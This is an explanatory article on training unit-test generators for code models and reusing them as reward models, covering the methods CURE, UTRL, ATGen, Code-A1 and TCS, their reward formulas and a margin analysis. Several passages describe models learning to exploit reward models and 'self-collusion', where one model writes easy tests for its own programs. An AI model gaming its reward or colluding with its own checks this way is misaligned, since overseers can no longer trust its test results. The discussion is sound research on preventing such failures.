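# Reusing co-trained unit-test generators as reward models for other code models

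## What is a test generator, and what does it mean to reuse one as a reward model?

A test generator is a language model that writes unit tests for programming problems. A unit test consists of an input to a program and the output the program should give. To use the test, you run the program on the input and check whether its output matches the expected one. Programmers have long written unit tests by hand, but researchers now also have language models write them, mostly to judge programs written by language models. The model that writes the tests is called the tester, and the model whose programs it judges is called the coder.

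A reward model scores another model's outputs, either to pick the best one or to train that model to produce outputs that score higher. Some test generators are trained alongside one particular code model. Reusing such a test generator as a reward model means that you stop updating it and use its tests to score the outputs of a code model it never trained with. Several research groups report gains from doing this.

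### Unit tests and the execution table

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small problem that shows most of what can go right or wrong. A program receives a list of numbers and must cut it into three consecutive pieces. Each piece's score is its first number, and the program must print the lowest possible total score. For the list 1 2 3 12, the answer is 6.

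The first piece has to start at the first number, and the other two can start anywhere after it. So a correct program adds the first number to the two smallest of the rest. Suppose a coder also produces two wrong programs, one that adds the three smallest numbers in the list and one that adds the first three. Both print the correct answer, 6, on the example in the problem statement, so the example does not show that they are wrong.

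The input 1 2 3 with the output 6 is a correct but trivial test, because there is only one way to cut a list of three, and all three programs pass. The input 9 3 1 2 with the output 12 is correct and useful, because the wrong programs print 6 and 13. The input 8 2 5 1 with the output 9 is a wrong test because the answer is 11, so the correct program fails it. A fourth test, the input 2 3 4 1 with the output 6, comes from one of Wang and colleagues' trained models, which worked through every way of cutting the list before it stated the output. This test is correct, and the program that adds the first three numbers fails it, but the program that adds the three smallest passes because 1 + 2 + 3 is also 6.

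Running every program on every test gives an execution table:

| Program | 1 2 3 → 6 | 2 3 4 1 → 6 | 9 3 1 2 → 12 | 8 2 5 1 → 9 (wrong test) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number plus the two smallest of the rest (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| Three smallest numbers | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| First three numbers | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |

In general, the table for n programs and m tests holds a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. Pass counting scores each program by the sum of its row. In this example, it ranks the programs correctly even though one test in four is wrong. The wrong test doesn't affect the ranking because every program fails it.

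This is the usual case, according to Wang and colleagues, who observe that wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs. But if the tester had stated 8 instead of 9 for the list 8 2 5 1, it would have made the same mistake as the program that adds the three smallest numbers. That program would then have passed three tests and tied with the correct one. Wang and colleagues expect this sort of trouble when many tests are wrong, when the problem statement is ambiguous, and when the output is only yes or no, because a wrong test and a program that is wrong on the same input must then agree. They summarize the balance as the margin, which is the average lead per test of a correct program over a wrong one.

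In these experiments, a program counts as correct if it passes the ground-truth tests, the trusted tests that come with the problem. A program known to be correct, called a reference solution, can be used to check whether a generated test states the right output. Neither standard is perfect. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-A1* that even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem, so a faulty program can pass them all.

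A test with a correct expected output can also leave part of the requirement unchecked. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that only compares the returned list will pass a function that also reorders the original. Tests can also be too strict, and one that requires a particular order among equal items may reject a valid program.

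(Usage varies a little. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, call a whole bundle of input-output pairs one unit test, and a program passes only if it gets every pair right. A single pair is easier to reason about.)

### Selecting programs and training coders

The simplest use of a pass count is best-of-N selection, which samples N programs from the coder, runs them all on the same tests, and keeps the one that passes the most. The room for improvement can be large. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, an early OpenAI coding model solved 33.5% of problems with a single program. For 77.4% of them, at least one of 100 sampled programs was correct. A good selector could recover up to the difference between these two figures.

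Those figures come from *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which selection by generated tests took shape. *CodeT* uses one model to write both the programs and the tests. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. This raised a stronger OpenAI model's score on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. Most later work ignores agreement between programs and just counts the tests each program passes.

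Selection leaves the coder as it was. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, draws this line clearly: *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats best-of-N as a way to spend more computation when answering, since the weights of the generating model do not change. The other use of a pass count does change them. In reinforcement learning the coder writes programs, each program earns a reward, and an update to the weights makes high-reward programs more likely next time. (The literature often calls the coder the policy in this setting.)

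The co-training papers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or something very close to it, for that update. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO needs less compute because it replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of programs the coder writes for the same problem. The algorithm subtracts this average from each program's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive result makes the coder more likely to write that program, and a negative result makes it less likely.

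The three programs in the table, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, would get pushes of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. If only the trivial test existed, all three would get the same reward and the coder would learn nothing. If the tester had shared the mistake about the three smallest numbers, the rewards would be 3, 3 and 1 and the pushes about +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4. In selection, a tie like that means choosing one answer at random from the tied programs, but in training, the update reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the correct one and makes the coder more likely to write it again.

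Selection has a similar problem. Sampling more programs raises the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that an incorrect one scores well because of a flaw in the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that for flawed reward models in general, sampling more outputs can make it easier to find ones that exploit the flaws. Ma and colleagues saw something similar with generated tests in one of their settings, where selection got worse as the number of candidate programs grew.

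### Tests in place of a learned score

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Many developers prefer not to use one for code. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded programs by running them against predefined tests. The company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation.

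Generated tests could provide the same kind of reward on problems for which nobody has written tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, describe the appeal of these tests as "executable evidence rather than a generic scalar reward". This is fair, but while running the program is exact, the expected output still comes from a language model. The reward therefore still depends on a fallible learned model, which now predicts what the program should print instead of scoring the program.

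Stating the output for one chosen input is often much easier than solving the whole problem, because the tester can choose an input small enough to work through step by step. Wang and colleagues instruct the tester to start from an input it can handle reliably and to change the input if it is unsure of the output. Unlike a single score from a neural network, generated tests can also be checked one by one. Running a reference solution once shows whether a test's stated output is right, and someone who finds a bad test can discard it and keep the rest.

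A set of tests can also be reused across candidate programs. If the tester writes the tests from the problem statement alone (black-box testing), they depend only on the problem, so the same set works for any number of programs. A scalar reward model, by contrast, has to process every new program. Checking sixteen programs against sixteen tests takes sixteen test generations and 256 runs, and each further program adds only sixteen runs.

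How much compute this takes depends on the tester. One of Wang and colleagues' testers, which reasons at length before it answers, uses about 2,800 tokens (word fragments) per test on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, so sixteen tests take about 45,000 tokens. A scalar model, which scores each program in one reading, may well use less compute for a handful of candidates, but the tests become worth generating when many programs share them.

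White-box testing, where the tester also sees the candidate program, gives up part of this saving. Xu and colleagues have their tester look at each candidate and write one test for it, then pool the tests and run every candidate on all of them. Without pooling, the counts would not be comparable, because each program would be run only on the test written against it.

### Co-training, and why its testers might serve other coders

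Ma and colleagues trained their tester separately, on examples of good tests. Co-training instead trains a tester and a coder together. In its simplest form, the coder earns reward for passing the tester's tests, and the tester earns reward for writing tests that a correct program passes and the coder's wrong programs fail. Some versions use trusted tests, rather than the tester's, to reward the coder. The tester and the coder can be two models or one model in two roles.

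Co-training is attractive because it gives the tester a steady supply of realistic bugs. A coder in training writes both correct and incorrect programs, and Wang and colleagues argue that the incorrect ones reveal typical mistakes, which help the tester learn to tell good code from bad. As the coder improves, it stops making the mistakes that are easy to catch, and the tester has to look for harder ones.

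A trained black-box test generator can be reused with other code models because it needs only a problem statement to write tests, and those tests can run on any model's program. Its ability to predict correct outputs should carry over, since the correct output doesn't depend on which model wrote the program. Its choice of inputs is less certain to carry over, because a generator trained to expose one model's common mistakes may choose inputs that miss another's.

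Xu and colleagues found that their tests improved selection among programs from strong outside models, and took this as a sign that the tester had learned "broadly useful failure modes rather than only self-play artifacts". The result fits that reading, but it would also fit a tester that merely gives the right output more often, which would help with any coder and require no special knowledge of how programs fail. Liang and colleagues similarly warn that showing better code selection is not the same as showing that the tests are correct.

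### How reuse can differ from training

"It works on other coders" can mean at least five things, and they don't stand or fall together.

- The new coder may be another size of the same model family. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a tester and a coder that both started from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and used the tests to select programs from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Relatives probably make similar mistakes. This helps if the tester has learned to catch those mistakes and hurts if it makes them too.
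- The new coder may come from another family. Wang and colleagues let a tester built on Qwen3-4B choose among programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, whose typical bugs it had no chance to learn from in training.
- The new coder may be stronger than the one in training, or than the tester itself. Its remaining bugs are likely to be rarer and subtler, and to show only on inputs whose outputs are hard to work out. Strength is a separate matter from family: a coder from a better-known company can still be the weaker programmer.
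- The task may differ. Co-training has mostly used short, self-contained problems with one right output per input. Tests for ordinary software may also need a database in a certain state, stand-ins for other components, and clean-up afterwards.
- The tests may serve as a training reward instead of a selector. The coder then changes in response to the tests while the tester stays fixed. Shao and colleagues noted that an old reward model may no longer be good enough once the policy has moved on, and they tried retraining theirs on fresh outputs as they went. A frozen tester gets no such refresher.

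One experiment can change several of these at once. Wang and colleagues used their Qwen3-4B tester to provide the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a coder that is larger than the tester, belongs to an earlier generation of the same family, and changed throughout the run.

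## How are these testers trained, and on whose mistakes?

How useful a tester is to a new coder depends on what its training rewarded and which incorrect programs that training included. Five methods published between June 2025 and September 2026 differ on both.

### A tester that learns from its own wrong programs

CURE (June 2025) trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, and used 4,500 programming-contest problems from CodeContests. For each problem, the model writes sixteen programs and, from the problem statement alone, sixteen tests. Ground-truth tests then sort the programs into correct and wrong ones, so the tester learns from the model's own latest mistakes.

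In its role as coder, the model earns a point for every ground-truth test its program passes. The generated tests play no part in that reward. In its role as tester, it earns a reward for each test that depends on how all sixteen programs fare on it. Let w be the number of wrong programs and p the number of wrong programs that pass the test. Let c be 1 if every correct program passes the test, and 0 otherwise. Then

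reward = c × w − p

With four programs, two of them correct, the possible cases look like this:

| Test | Correct program A | Correct program B | Wrong program C | Wrong program D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, exposes both bugs | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| Correct, misses one bug | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1 |
| Correct but trivial | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Wrong, and no program agrees with it | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
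| Wrong, and one wrong program agrees with it | fail | fail | pass | fail | −1 |
| Wrong, and both wrong programs agree with it | fail | fail | pass | pass | −2 |

A test that fails only one of the two correct programs also has c = 0, so the last three rewards would be the same. The trivial test and the wrong test that every program fails both score 0, which suits pass counting because neither changes the ranking. A wrong test has a negative score only when a wrong program passes it. Wang and colleagues derive the reward from the margin, so each test's reward is roughly the amount it adds to the lead of correct programs over wrong ones.

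The formula printed in Wang and colleagues' paper needs a small correction. To check whether the correct programs pass, it multiplies over all the programs, so a single wrong program makes the product 0. A test that exposes both bugs would then score 0, the same as a test that every program fails. The paper's explanation in words makes clear that the product should include only the correct programs.

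The tester learns most from problems that the coder solves some of the time. If all sixteen programs are correct, every test scores 0 and the tester learns nothing. If all sixteen are wrong, there is no correct program to check a test's output against, and a test would earn reward under the formula for any output that the programs don't print. An implementation would have to skip such problems. Before training, the 7B model solved about 21% of held-out CodeContests problems per attempt, so groups with both correct and wrong programs should be common, but the tester probably learns little from the hardest problems.

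The ground-truth tests can also miss bugs. A program with a missed bug is treated as correct, so a generated test that catches the bug loses its reward.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass and 0 to the rest. This encourages trivial tests. After 100 training steps on the 14B model, the full reward did better on both measures. The missed-bug rate (how often a wrong program passes a correct test) was 42.2% with the simple reward and still 36.5% with the full one. The shared-error rate (how often a wrong program passes a wrong test) was 14.7% with the simple reward and 9.1% with the full one.

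Test accuracy improved far more, rising by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks for the 7B and 14B models. The tester picks its own inputs, so some of this gain may come from choosing easier ones.

The Qwen3-4B version, which Wang and colleagues later paired with other coders, was trained with a different reward, meant to shorten its long answers. Among tests that score above the average for their problem, shorter answers earn more, and the longer half get a penalty. All other tests get the same fixed penalty. The change cut the average answer to 64.8% of its previous length, but it also discarded the size of the original score. A test that exposes ten wrong programs has no advantage over one that exposes five, as long as both beat the average. The tester in the best-known reuse experiments therefore learned from a cruder signal than the original formula provides. It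 also trained for only 50 steps, compared with 350 for the larger models.

### Rewarding a whole set of tests

CURE scores each test separately, so sixteen tests can all get the full score for catching the same bug. UTRL (August 2025) scores the whole set of tests together. Lee and colleagues used two models, a tester and a coder. Their 15,249 problems came from TACO, another collection of contest problems, and each had a reference solution. The tester reads the problem statement and writes a list of tests.

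The reward has two parts. The first, the discrimination reward, is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one correct test. To compute it, Lee and colleagues run the reference solution on every test, set aside the tests it fails, and run eight programs from the coder on the rest. In their example, three of five tests are correct and four of six programs fail at least one of the three, so this reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

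(Here too the printed formula is wrong, and the version of March 2026 still has the error. It counts a program as detected if it *passes* at least one correct test. The text and the illustration both use the sensible rule.)

The second part, the validity reward, is the number of correct tests divided by the number of tests written or by 12, whichever is larger. The minimum of 12 stops the tester from playing safe. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the tester shrank its sets to the two or three examples already in the problem statement, which are sure to be correct. The full reward is

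reward = 0.85 × discrimination + 0.15 × validity

These weights penalize wrong tests only lightly. In a set of twelve tests, each wrong one lowers the tester's score by 0.0125, while catching one more of the eight programs raises it by about 0.106. The tester can therefore write eight more wrong tests to catch one more program and still score higher. That is reasonable in training, where the reference solution removes wrong tests before they do harm. But a reused tester usually works without a reference solution, so its wrong tests stay in the pass count.

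Lee and colleagues trained for 50 steps with different weights on validity and discrimination. The share of correct tests was 64.3% with validity alone, 57.2% with the mixture and 49.7% with discrimination alone. The mixture was still the best at selecting programs, so accepting a few more wrong tests can be worthwhile, at least for the two Qwen coders in that comparison. Longer training with the mixture brought the share of wrong tests below 35%.

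The two models train in turns. In the main run, the tester trained for 50 steps against the untrained coder. The coder then trained for 330 steps, with a reward equal to the share of the tester's correct tests that its program passed. The tester then trained for another 170 steps against the improved coder. The discrimination reward fell from 0.626 to 0.375 when the improved coder was introduced, then rose to 0.447. A third round brought no notable gain.

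Lee and colleagues interpret the fall in reward as a sign that the coder's programs had become harder to tell from the reference solution, which is probably part of the explanation. But the eight programs include correct ones, which pass any correct test, so the reward also falls when the coder solves more problems, even if the remaining bugs are no subtler.

Some UTRL testers had only the first round of training, so they learned only from the mistakes of an untrained coder. These include the Qwen3-14B tester and a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct version that Lee and colleagues built for a comparison with CURE. The back-and-forth between tester and coder therefore can't explain anything these two testers do well.

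### Wrong programs from an outside model

The wrong programs can also come from a model that isn't being trained. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) sampled them from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 programming problems from APPS and Codeforces, which produced 16,822 training pairs of a problem and a wrong program. Its testers, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, take both the problem and the program as input (white-box testing) and write one test meant to make the program fail.

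The reward adds three parts with equal weight:

- Accuracy: the reference solution prints the output that the test states.
- Attack: the stated output is correct and the wrong program crashes or prints something else.
- Format: the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags.

A correct test that misses the bug therefore earns two of the three parts. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the choice of input separately, whether or not the tester got the output right. With that reward, 62.6% of the tester's inputs would have exposed the bug if paired with the right output, compared with 47.1% under the standard reward. But the tester stated the right output for only 44.7% of its inputs, compared with 65.6%. In both cases, about 30% of the tests were correct and caught the bug. The inputs that break programs are often corner cases, whose outputs are the hardest to predict.

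To make the training harder over time, Li and colleagues search for wrong programs that the tester fails to catch. After the tester writes a test, GPT-4o-mini writes more programs for the same problem. If one of them passes the new test but fails the human-written tests, it replaces the old program in the training data. In their "adaptive" mode, they search only when the tester has caught the current program.

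Li and colleagues describe this as a contest with a code generator that "continuously crafts harder bugs". That description is generous, because GPT-4o-mini never learns from the exchange and isn't shown the test it is meant to evade. All the extra difficulty comes from filtering its ordinary output. With up to ten attempts per search, 17.1% of the programs met the condition, compared with 23.0% for twenty attempts and only 23.7% for thirty.

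The adaptive search seems to matter less than the rest of the training. Before training, 14.4% of the 7B model's tests were correct and caught the bug. Reinforcement learning on the fixed set of wrong programs, with no adversary, raised this to 34.0%, and the adaptive search raised it to 37.0%.

The kind of mistake also seems to matter. In another experiment, Li and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to plant a subtle bug instead of trying to solve the problem. Testers trained on these planted bugs caught 32.7% of the bugs in the evaluation, while testers trained on natural ones caught 36.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that planted bugs are unrealistic and mislead the tester. However, the programs in the evaluation were also natural attempts by GPT-4o-mini, so the result may only show that a tester does best on the kind of mistake it trained on. If so, a tester might work less well when reused on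 a different coder.

### Self-collusion and separate models

When one model writes both the programs and the tests, white-box testing creates a risk that it will write easy tests. Suppose the coder role is rewarded when its program passes the generated tests, and the tester role is rewarded when the program fails them. A trivial test then lowers the tester's reward but raises the coder's. Because the same weights produce both outputs, the model as a whole loses nothing by writing easy tests. If it can see the program, it can easily find an input that the program handles well.

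*Code-A1* (March 2026) calls this self-collusion. It argues that a single model must write its tests without seeing the program, which makes the tests generic. It instead uses two models with opposite goals, so that the coder's rewards never reach the tester's weights and the tester can safely look at the program.

Using separate models for the coder and the test writer is one way to remove the incentive to write easy tests, but there are others. In CURE, the coder's reward comes only from ground-truth tests, so easy generated tests don't increase it. Training each role on its own reward also weakens the incentive, because the test writer then gets no direct credit for the coder's success. The argument for separate models is strongest when the coder is rewarded for passing generated tests and both roles share a total reward. *Code-A1* doesn't measure how often collusion happens, because its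 single-model baseline sees only the problem statement.

In Code-A1, the coder and the tester start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct checkpoint, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. They train on 9,688 hard problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset in which every problem has a reference solution. The coder writes eight programs per problem, and the tester writes eight sets of five tests for each program. The tester is updated on only one program's sets, the ones whose rewards vary the most, because they carry the most information about which tests work better.

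A store called the Mistake Book keeps the tests that earlier programs failed, and drops a test once the coder's programs pass it. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and on the new ones. The tester's reward is

reward = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × difficulty

where validity is the share of its tests that are correct, run without error and don't repeat each other. Difficulty is (old pass rate − new pass rate + 1) / 2, which compares the program's results on the stored tests and the new ones. If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, difficulty is 0.7. With three valid tests out of five, the reward is 0.65. When the store is empty, difficulty is 1 minus the new pass rate.

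If the tester generates a usable input but predicts the wrong output, Code-A1 substitutes the reference solution's output and keeps the test. The tester loses some validity reward but can still earn the difficulty reward for a good input. As with UTRL, this correction isn't available when someone reuses the tester without a reference solution.

In one experiment, the coder depended little on the tester's outputs. Wang and colleagues had the 1.5B tester write only inputs and took every output from the reference solution. The coder's average score on three benchmarks barely changed, from 56.95% to 56.59%, but the tester's accuracy when it later had to state outputs itself fell from 27.1% to 11.2%. So co-training can produce a good coder and a tester that is nearly useless on its own. Even with the full method, the 7B tester stated the right output for only 36.8% of its tests on a benchmark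 of real-world functions, up from 27.7% before training.

The evidence for separate models is also weaker than the argument for them. Wang and colleagues rate testers by multiplying test accuracy by the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests catch. Code-A1 scored 7.1 at 1.5B and 19.7 at 7B, while the single-model baseline scored 6.8 and 19.5. When the separate 1.5B tester couldn't see the program, it scored 5.6, below the single model. This suggests that the benefit comes from seeing the program, and that separation helps mainly by making it safe to show the program to the tester.

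### Correct tests first, counterexamples second

Test Cases Scaling, or TCS (September 2026), uses a single white-box model, the arrangement that *Code-A1* warns against. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem as CURE does, by scoring the model's programs only on the tests in the dataset. They started from two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. From TACO's 25,433 problems, they kept the 6,318 that had at least 50 tests and at least one submitted solution that passed them all. With this many tests per problem, a faulty program is less likely to pass as correct.

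The tester sees the problem and one of the model's own recent programs, and writes a single test. Training has two stages:

1. In the first stage, the test earns 1 if the reference solution prints the stated output and the test isn't copied from the examples in the problem. The program can be correct or wrong, as long as it runs.
2. In the second stage, the tester sees only wrong programs. The test earns 1 if it meets the conditions of the first stage and the wrong program fails it. Otherwise it earns 0.

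The second reward is closer to a tester's purpose, but it is a poor one to start training with. A weak tester rarely gives the right output, and only some of its correct tests will expose a given bug. If it gets 10% of outputs right and a tenth of those tests catch the bug, one test in a hundred earns a reward. Xu and colleagues sample sixteen answers at a time, so about 85% of groups would contain no success, and the tester would learn nothing from them.

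If the tester first learns to give the correct output in 75% of its tests, and a tenth of those correct tests still catch the bug, about 71% of groups contain at least one success. These numbers are made up, but the 1.5B model behaved similarly. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the second reward from the beginning, it received almost no reward for many steps.

They switch stages when about 75% of the generated tests are correct, which took 200 steps for the 1.5B model and 40 for the 7B model. Staying in the first stage wouldn't solve the problem either, because trivial tests earn full reward there. With the same compute, a model trained only in the first stage gained only modestly from using its tests to select programs.

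TCS also gives some evidence on whether it matters whose mistakes a tester learns from. Xu and colleagues trained another tester without training it to code. Its tests were useful for selection, but on programs from the TCS model they did worse than the TCS model's own tests. Xu and colleagues think the improving coder supplied harder mistakes to learn from. Another possibility is that learning to code made the TCS model better at predicting outputs.

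### What "without ground truth" means

CURE and UTRL both depend on trusted material. CURE needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it uses ground-truth tests to label the programs. UTRL needs no ground-truth tests, as Lee and colleagues say, but it uses a reference solution to check the tests it generates. Liang and colleagues make the same point in their survey, noting that a method without a reference implementation can still have reference supervision.

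Reference solutions and ground-truth tests can partly replace each other. Running a reference solution on any valid input gives the correct output, which turns that input into a ground-truth test. Ground-truth tests can also identify correct programs among the coder's attempts, and these programs can then check new tests. CURE in effect does this, but it depends on the coder solving the problem at least once, while a reference solution works however weak the coder is.

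The rewards also differ in how they treat wrong tests. CURE's standard reward penalizes a wrong test more when more wrong programs pass it, which directly discourages the tester from making the same mistakes as the coder. In UTRL, ATGen and TCS, the penalty for a wrong test does not depend on whether wrong programs pass it, and Code-A1 corrects a test's expected output before running the programs. These four methods reduce shared errors only by making wrong tests rarer.

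| Method | Starting models for the tester | Training problems | Tester sees | Source of wrong programs | What earns the tester reward | Trusted material in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 14B-Instruct; Qwen3-4B | 4,500 from CodeContests | Problem | The same model as it trains | Tests that all correct programs pass and wrong ones fail | Ground-truth tests |
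| UTRL | Mainly Qwen3-4B; also Qwen3-14B | 15,249 from TACO | Problem | A separate coder, updated between rounds | Share of programs caught (weight 0.85) and share of tests correct (0.15) | Reference solutions |
| ATGen | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 7B-Instruct | 3,000 from APPS and Codeforces, including those for evaluation | Problem and program | GPT-4o-mini, which does not train | Correct output, caught bug and right format, equally weighted | Reference solutions and human-written tests |
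| Code-A1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct 1.5B, 3B and 7B | 9,688 from KodCode | Problem and program | A separate coder that trains at the same time | Valid tests and tests harder than the stored ones, equally weighted | Reference solutions |
| TCS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and 7B | 6,318 from TACO | Problem and program | The same model as it trains | Correct tests at first, then correct tests that expose a bug | Reference solutions and ground-truth tests |

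## Under what conditions can a tester judge a coder it was not trained with?

A tester can rank a new coder's programs if its tests favour correct programs over wrong ones on average. Wang and colleagues derived this condition when they designed CURE's reward. Whether it holds depends on both the tester and the mistakes in the programs, so a tester that works well for one coder can fail for another.

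### The margin

Take one correct program, one wrong program and one generated test. After both programs run on the test, the correct program's lead has gone up by one, gone down by one or stayed the same. In the list-cutting problem, suppose the wrong program adds the three smallest numbers:

- The input 9 3 1 2 with the output 12 is a correct test, and the wrong program fails it. The lead goes up by one.
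- The input 8 2 5 1 with the output 8 is a wrong test that contains the wrong program's own mistake. The wrong program passes, the correct one fails, and the lead goes down by one.
- Both programs pass on 1 2 3 with the output 6, and both fail on 8 2 5 1 with the output 9. The lead stays the same.

Three probabilities determine how often each outcome occurs: the test accuracy (p_u), and the rates at which a wrong program passes correct tests (the missed-bug rate, p_01) and wrong tests (the shared-error rate, p_00). The lead goes up with probability p_u(1 − p_01) and down with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. The average change per test is the margin:

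μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Wang and colleagues prove that as the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program passes more tests than the incorrect one tends to 1 if and only if μ is positive. The probability tends to 0 if μ is negative, and to one half if μ is zero and some tests distinguish between the two programs.

Rearranging the condition μ > 0 gives

p_u / (1 − p_u) > p_00 / (1 − p_01)

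A tester with 73% accuracy writes about 2.7 correct tests for every wrong one. Pass counting then works as long as the wrong program is less than 2.7 times as likely to pass a wrong test as to fail a correct one.

Before CURE, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) used the same probability model in *B4* to look for the best way to choose a program from an execution table. They concluded that pass counting is a poor rule when many tests are wrong. Their alternative is to find the most probable division of the programs and tests into correct and wrong ones. It beat the strongest existing rule by up to a relative 50% in the hardest settings, where few programs were correct. A negative margin therefore rules out pass counting, but a different rule may still get useful information from the same table.

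### What a new coder changes

If the tester writes its tests from the problem statement alone, p_u depends only on the tester and the problem. The other two rates describe how wrong programs behave on the tests, so they depend on the coder too. Replacing the coder therefore changes the margin even though the tests stay the same.

The first row of the table illustrates this with CURE's results on the benchmark LiveBench. Its missed-bug and shared-error rates are those the full reward produced when Wang and colleagues compared it with the simpler one. Its accuracy comes from the fully trained 14B model, which stated the right output in 73.3% of its tests. These figures come from two training runs, so the row is an example rather than a measurement. The other rows keep the accuracy at 73% and use invented rates for a coder whose bugs are harder to catch.

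| Missed-bug rate (p_01) | Shared-error rate (p_00) | Margin (μ) | Tests that guarantee 95% reliability | Tests that 95% reliability actually takes | Chance that the correct program leads after 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.365 | 0.091 | 0.44 | 32 | 7 | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 0.091 | 0.12 | 407 | about 35 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.038 | 4,150 | about 500 | 52% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.016 | none | none | 37% |

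The guarantee in the fourth column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. With m tests, the correct program leads the wrong one with probability at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/2). Wang and colleagues use a looser version, with 8 in place of 2, because they allow each test's result to vary over twice its real range. Their version would require about 125 tests in the first row instead of 32. Both versions cover the worst case. The numbers in the fifth column are far smaller because they are calculated directly from the three outcomes.

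Missed bugs shrink the first term of the margin towards zero, so the tester needs more tests, but they can't make the margin negative on their own. Shared errors can make it negative, as in the last row, where generating more tests makes the selection worse. The correct program leads about 37% of the time after sixteen tests, but only about 17% of the time after a thousand.

The example also suggests that most of the improvement from training a tester comes from stating outputs correctly, which is the part that should carry over to new coders. At 73% accuracy, the margin drops only from 0.44 to 0.38 if we replace the full reward's missed-bug and shared-error rates with the higher rates that CURE's simpler reward produced. If we keep the full reward's rates but use the 14B model's LiveBench accuracy before training, 27.8%, the margin drops to 0.11.

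*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the missed-bug rate depends on who wrote the bugs. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*.) The researchers collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. Tests built mainly from language models' output missed human-written bugs far more often than bugs in model-written programs. Models' programs also did much better on the models' own tests than on official contest tests. The models' error patterns formed a tight cluster, while the human ones were spread out.

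A tester trained on one model's wrong programs is likely to do better on another model's bugs than on human ones. But it could miss many of a coder's bugs if they are unusual, even if every test states the right output. Ma and colleagues took programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, whose expected outputs come from reference solutions, and submitted them to LeetCode, the contest site. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

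White-box testing, where the tester sees the code, weakens the claim that accuracy depends only on the tester. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) warns that tests written this way can capture what the code currently does instead of what it should do. If the tester copies a program's mistake into the expected output, its accuracy falls and its shared-error rate rises. How often this happens may depend on how plausible the coder's wrong programs look. ATGen, Code-A1 and TCS all show the program to the tester, so a new coder can change all three rates for their testers.

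### A stricter condition

Xu and colleagues give a similar guarantee for TCS, but for a whole set of candidates. They write α for the probability that a test is wrong, which is 1 − p_u. They write δ for the probability that a test is correct and a given wrong program fails it, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If the N candidates include at least one correct program, and K is the total number of tests, the probability of selecting a wrong program is at most

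(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

The guarantee requires δ > α. In CURE's notation, δ is p_u(1 − p_01), so

δ − α = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)

This is the margin with the shared-error rate set to 1. In effect, Xu and colleagues assume that every wrong test gives a point to the wrong program, although most wrong tests fail both programs. Their condition is sufficient for pass counting to be reliable, but not necessary. With a missed-bug rate of 36.5%, it requires the tester to be right more than 61% of the time, while μ > 0 requires only about 13% if the shared-error rate is 9.1%. In the second row of the table, δ is 0.146 and α is 0.27, so the TCS bound gives no guarantee, although the margin is positive and about 35 tests would be enough.

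The stricter condition is still useful for a new coder. It can be applied without knowing how often the coder and the tester make the same mistakes, because the bound already covers the worst case. Only the accuracy and the missed-bug rate matter, though the missed-bug rate still depends on the coder.

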